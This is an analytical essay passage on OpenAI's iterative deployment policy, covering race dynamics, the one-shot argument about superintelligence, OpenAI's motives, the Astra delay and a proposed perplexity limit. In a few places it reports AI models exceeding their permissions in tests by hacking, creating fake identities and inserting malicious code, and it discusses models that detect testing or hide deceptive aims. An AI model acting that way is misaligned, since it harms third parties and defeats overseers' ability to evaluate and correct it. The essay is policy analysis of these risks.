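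This sequence alone doesn't show how much of it ChatGPT caused. Musk had a political complaint, and Meta had its own research program. But Google reportedly decided internally to accept more risk, which is difficult to explain without ChatGPT.

### Whether fear of rivals hurried OpenAI

Fear of rivals may also have hastened ChatGPT's release. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times (*How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, 2023) that OpenAI's executives worried that another company would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was out. They decided to update an older, unreleased chatbot and release it quickly, and ChatGPT appeared 13 days later. The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) added that staff had heard rumors of a chatbot at Anthropic. Brockman recalled that OpenAI wanted to test its servers before GPT-4, and the company could have had both reasons.

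Anthropic did have an unreleased model. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This partly supports the critics, because other labs' releases removed Anthropic's reason for holding Claude back. But if the rumors about the model did influence OpenAI, then Claude contributed to the race even before its release.

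OpenAI also appears to be spending less time testing its models before release. It held GPT-4 back for about six months, but in 2024 The Washington Post reported that it had squeezed the safety tests for a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers had only days to examine new models, when they used to have months, and linked this to pressure to stay competitive. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

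OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can do in days what used to take weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't prove that OpenAI tests less thoroughly. But automation wouldn't necessarily help find dangers that people discover only after two months of experimenting with a model.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's risky release, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. Even so, the least careful lab can now affect how careful OpenAI has to be, much as in the race model.

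Better tools and more computing power would produce frequent releases even without a race, so the pace of releases that worried Carroll in 2026 doesn't prove there is one. Cases where a company changed its plans, reportedly because of a rival, are stronger evidence.

### Would the race have come anyway?

OpenAI's defenders can answer that the race was coming with or without it. In May 2015, before the company existed, Altman wrote in an email to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). OpenAI also wrote in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) that it had realized in early 2017, years before ChatGPT, that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. ChatGPT made that money much easier to raise,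 but OpenAI would have looked for it anyway.

Commenters on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a LessWrong post that defends OpenAI, gave widely different estimates of how much the company sped up AI development. One thought Google and others were probably only about six months from releasing their own chatbots. Another guessed that something like ChatGPT would have taken three to seven years longer to develop without OpenAI, but stressed that this was a rough figure.

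These estimates are for different scenarios, so both could be right. The six-month estimate is for a world in which OpenAI did not release ChatGPT in late 2022. The estimate of three to seven years is for a world in which OpenAI never did its earlier research on building much larger language models and training them with human feedback. If both are roughly correct, OpenAI's research sped up AI far more than the launch of ChatGPT did. That would weaken the case against iterative deployment, but not the case against OpenAI.

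The second commenter said the answer depends on which of two extreme worlds ours is closer to. In one, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, whatever the labs discover. OpenAI's work then doesn't make AGI arrive sooner, and it gives researchers useful systems to study earlier. In the other, AGI arrives after a series of discoveries, and a lab that makes one of them sooner brings AGI closer. The commenter thought the real world was nearer to the second. But even in the first, a release could make AGI arrive sooner, because labs can buy only as much computing power as investors will pay for, and ChatGPT made investors willing to pay for far more.

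The post itself offers a different defense, arguing that OpenAI has reduced the danger from AI, mainly by releasing products that were useful but visibly fallible, so that the public could discuss AI in concrete terms. It also warns that attacking OpenAI for what its openness reveals will teach other companies to disclose less. The commenter who put Google six months behind thought that OpenAI had probably shortened timelines, but that a slower series of releases might have left people too comfortable to notice what was happening.

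The defense that "someone else would have done it" is stronger for ChatGPT's launch in 2022, when several companies could have released a chatbot before long, than for the pace of releases in 2026. Every lab can say it about its own releases, and they can all be right even though together they go faster than any of them would like. *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026 and that both Musk and Altman backed him, so the people who would supposedly have raced anyway now say they would prefer to go slower.

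## Whether the lessons carry over, and whether safety is the real reason

Releases that speed up the race could still be worthwhile if they teach people enough about making AI safe. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky doubts that they can, because he thinks humanity will get only one try at artificial superintelligence (ASI). He directs his argument at AI companies in general, not at OpenAI's release policy.

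### The Mars Observer

One of his examples is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA launched in September 1992 on a mission that cost $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidizer vapors, which built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted.

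NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the physics of the gases involved. But no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity, and once the probe had left, nobody could replace the valve. Yudkowsky thinks the probe would have failed much sooner without the earlier missions, but that NASA hadn't learned enough from them to prevent the failure.

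He considers superintelligence a much harder case. Researchers understand what happens inside a language model far less well than NASA understood its gases, and if a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to apply the lesson. Researchers can also safely experiment only on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and unlike a space probe, an AI that reasons correctly will know that it is too weak. Its good behavior is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger AI will do when it could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

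This directly challenges OpenAI's loop of release, learning and correction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, had made a similar objection in 2023, when Altman sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Soares didn't think releasing weak systems would help with the one-shot problems or smooth out the sharp changes he expected. The draft said that releases would "avoid" a one-shot scenario, while the published version said only that they would "minimize" such scenarios. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much of the problem remains.

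OpenAI's later claim that progress is continuous doesn't answer this objection, since the Mars Observer's journey to Mars was continuous too and the mission still failed. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay in a series of personal views, adds that continuous doesn't mean slow. OpenAI expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. Change on that scale could be smooth and still leave people no time to correct a mistake.

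### How much carries over

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have answered earlier versions of the one-shot argument. Carlsmith pointed out that people can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Christiano thought Yudkowsky tended to slide from "we must get the first critical try right" to "we can't learn anything from experiments before it". In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a defender replied that Yudkowsky had always been asking whether people would learn enough, not whether they would learn anything.

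Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, has given a fuller reply in discussions with Yudkowsky's supporters. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, with no clear point at which superintelligence arrives. If models were developing a tendency to deceive people and pursue their own aims, he thinks they would fail in increasingly serious ways. Even if a lab's tests missed these failures, people would see them in real use well before any model could kill everyone. He finds it unlikely that a model would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He does worry that companies might explain the failures away, but humanity would still have had many chances to correct the problem.

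Critics answer that a lab will fix only the failures it can see. A model that has stopped misbehaving in tests may be safe, or its developers may have trained away only the behavior they knew how to detect. The developers can't tell which is true until the model is capable enough for the difference to matter.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, called the disagreement quantitative. He thinks each level of AI ability carries some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can reduce that chance substantially. How much it helps depends partly on how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones, and on how much time people have with them. Alexander says OpenAI's releases use up that time. So someone can agree with Marks rather than Yudkowsky and still object to the pace, because releasing models too quickly makes the lessons from them less useful.

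Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's models would differ so little. Trager's condition conflicts with Alexander's if AI keeps advancing at the same speed, because smaller changes mean less time between releases, and a lab can have both small changes and long gaps only if it slows down.

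Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Barak predicted visible failures, and many have occurred. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. But, like the July hacks, these actions came to light during testing, not in public use.

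It is also unclear how well the methods for catching such failures will keep working. In November 2026 Pachocki wrote that as models improve, he expected the main ways of auditing their alignment to deteriorate further, and that models would increasingly be able to tell when they were being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki doesn't share Yudkowsky's conclusion, but he describes a similar difficulty, that good behavior in tests becomes weaker evidence as the stakes rise.

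If few lessons from weaker models carry over to the systems that could kill everyone, then any speeding up of the race only adds to that danger, though releases could still help people deal with misuse or adjust to the technology. If many lessons carry over, that is a strong reason to experiment on weaker models. But it isn't a reason to release them unless Barak is right that real use exposes problems that tests miss.

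### Four claims about OpenAI's motives

Critics who question why OpenAI releases its models are making at least four different claims.

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander raised the possibility that OpenAI is insincere, and that it might be a normal company that wants to make money and puts out pleasant statements to defuse criticism. He was writing a few months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had also published fine statements about doing good. Alexander said he hated this conclusion about OpenAI and was trying to resist it. He ended by recommending that people thank OpenAI for its commitments and hold it to them.

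Soares told Altman that the argument for releasing weak systems struck him as a rationalization for carrying on with the work of making AI more capable. The motive he had in mind was enjoyment of that work rather than money. People who rationalize usually believe what they are saying, so his suspicion doesn't imply that OpenAI is dishonest.

In his 2025 reply to OpenAI, Mowshowitz called iterative deployment "primarily a business case, the same as everyone else's". He thought the safety case also favored releasing for now, but considered this "essentially a coincidence".

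Brundage objects to where OpenAI places the burden of proof. He wrote on X that its 2025 statement seemed to treat concerns as alarmist and to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acts on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping". The MIRI essay makes the same argument, that a company that thinks its product might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't, rather than leaving others to prove that it will. A company could misplace the burden of proof with good intentions, so the objection would stand even if OpenAI had no commercial interest.

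None of this refutes the argument for releasing, which can be assessed without considering OpenAI's motives. A surgeon who earns money from an operation may still be right that the patient needs it. But the motives matter to anyone relying on OpenAI's promise to change course, because OpenAI alone decides when to act on it. If Mowshowitz is right, the company has no particular reason to stop releasing when safety and its commercial interests no longer coincide.

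### Two accounts of GPT-2

OpenAI's best defense against the charge of post-hoc justification is GPT-2. In 2019 it first gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration, then released a partial version, and published the full model months later. Brundage, who took part in the discussions, said that OpenAI shared what it had learned at each step and that this "foreshadowed" iterative deployment. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it had at least part of the safety argument before it had much to sell. (Critics suspected a different motive even then. According to Nolan, some of them wondered whether the talk of danger was a publicity stunt.)

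OpenAI weakened this defense in 2025, when it attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief in a sudden jump and presented iterative deployment as the replacement. Brundage replied that none of the caution had depended on that belief. If he is right, OpenAI misdescribed its history in a way that made caution look outdated. Trager also had the impression that the company was offering possible justifications for future actions that might not meet its past safety standards.

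Altman's 2026 account is closer to Brundage's. He wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" in retrospect but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which again makes GPT-2 the origin of the policy. He still treats the precaution as a mistake because nothing bad happened, which is a poor way to judge precautions.

The 2019 episode also isn't enough to support OpenAI's argument. Slowing the release of one model to check the effects doesn't show that OpenAI had safety reasons for releasing ever stronger models at the pace it later chose.

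### What became of the 2023 commitments

When OpenAI made its argument in 2023, it pointed to arrangements meant to keep it honest, most of which are now weaker or gone.

OpenAI had capped its investors' returns partly so that unlimited profit wouldn't tempt it to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI drops safety pledge from mission statement in for-profit shift* (2026) reported that OpenAI had since given majority control to private investors who wanted uncapped returns. The newsletter, which covers online retail, probably overstates the loss of control, because OpenAI said when it restructured in October 2025 that its nonprofit would keep the power to appoint the company's board. But by OpenAI's reasoning in 2023, removing the cap strengthens the temptation to take risks. Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) reported that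 OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April 2026 don't include the Charter clause about stepping aside for a safety-conscious rival. OpenAI instead promises to cooperate with other AGI projects at difficult moments, which is a much looser commitment. It also promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, but the published principles don't explain what happened to the clause. The clause would have been more relevant in 2026 than ever before, because Anthropic, which was founded by people who left OpenAI over safety, had by several accounts taken the lead.

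OpenAI had also promised to say more about independent audits later in 2023. Outsiders do test OpenAI's models, as the British findings show, but this testing falls short of an audit if the company can decide for itself what to do about the results.

These changes don't prove that OpenAI was insincere in 2023. It may have meant every commitment and then found that it couldn't keep them and still raise enough money to stay in the race. But that explanation gives hardly more reason to rely on its promise to stop than dishonesty would, because the pressure to break the promise would be greatest when stopping mattered most.

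### Whether OpenAI has ever held back

The clearest case is Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing development of one of its own models because of such concerns. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release.

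OpenAI gave up training time and computing power in the slowdown. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic said it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So OpenAI slowed down while a leading rival did not, which is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI's safety statements are only for show.

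But the delay was short. Astra had launched by 11 September, five weeks after the announcement (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). And a company that cared only about money might have done the same. Semafor argued that "Safety is the product", since OpenAI wouldn't last long if it sold unreliable AI. Altman said in September that shifting the focus to safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in US companies (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). That confidence helps sales as well as safety policy. A harder test of OpenAI's motives would be a long delay to a profitable model when no scandal was making customers nervous.

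The cause of the delay also matters. OpenAI acted under its Preparedness Framework after internal tests of an unreleased model, not after watching the public use an earlier one. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "always said" it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety, and here it did. Mowshowitz's condition for supporting iterative deployment was that a lab use it partly to find out when to stop. In the Astra case, OpenAI found that out through a different safety policy.

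### The proposal for common limits

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for common limits partly addresses Brundage's complaint, because it puts the burden of proof on the lab that wants to pass a threshold.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Labs usually give the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls as predictions improve. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which the company measures on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but admits he doesn't know what they will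 be. He wants labs to stop at an agreed point until they have, for example, a better way to monitor models' reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each lab measures the loss on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. Davidmanheim had made the related objection that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word, which lowers their perplexity per fragment, so a comparison that ignored this would make them look closer to any limit than OpenAI's models.

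Kaplan also warned that a cap on perplexity could push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference comes from training after the stage that perplexity measures. The training that OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning, which a limit based on perplexity alone would miss. Pachocki did allow for "other measurements" alongside perplexity.

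The proposal is weak evidence about motive, because common limits would appeal both to a lab that sincerely feared losing control and to one that had fallen behind and wanted its rivals to wait. It also commits OpenAI to very little until the other labs agree. It would be easier to trust if someone outside the labs checked the figures. Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside the labs, while OpenAI, which had called for independent audits in 2023, didn't say who would do the checking.
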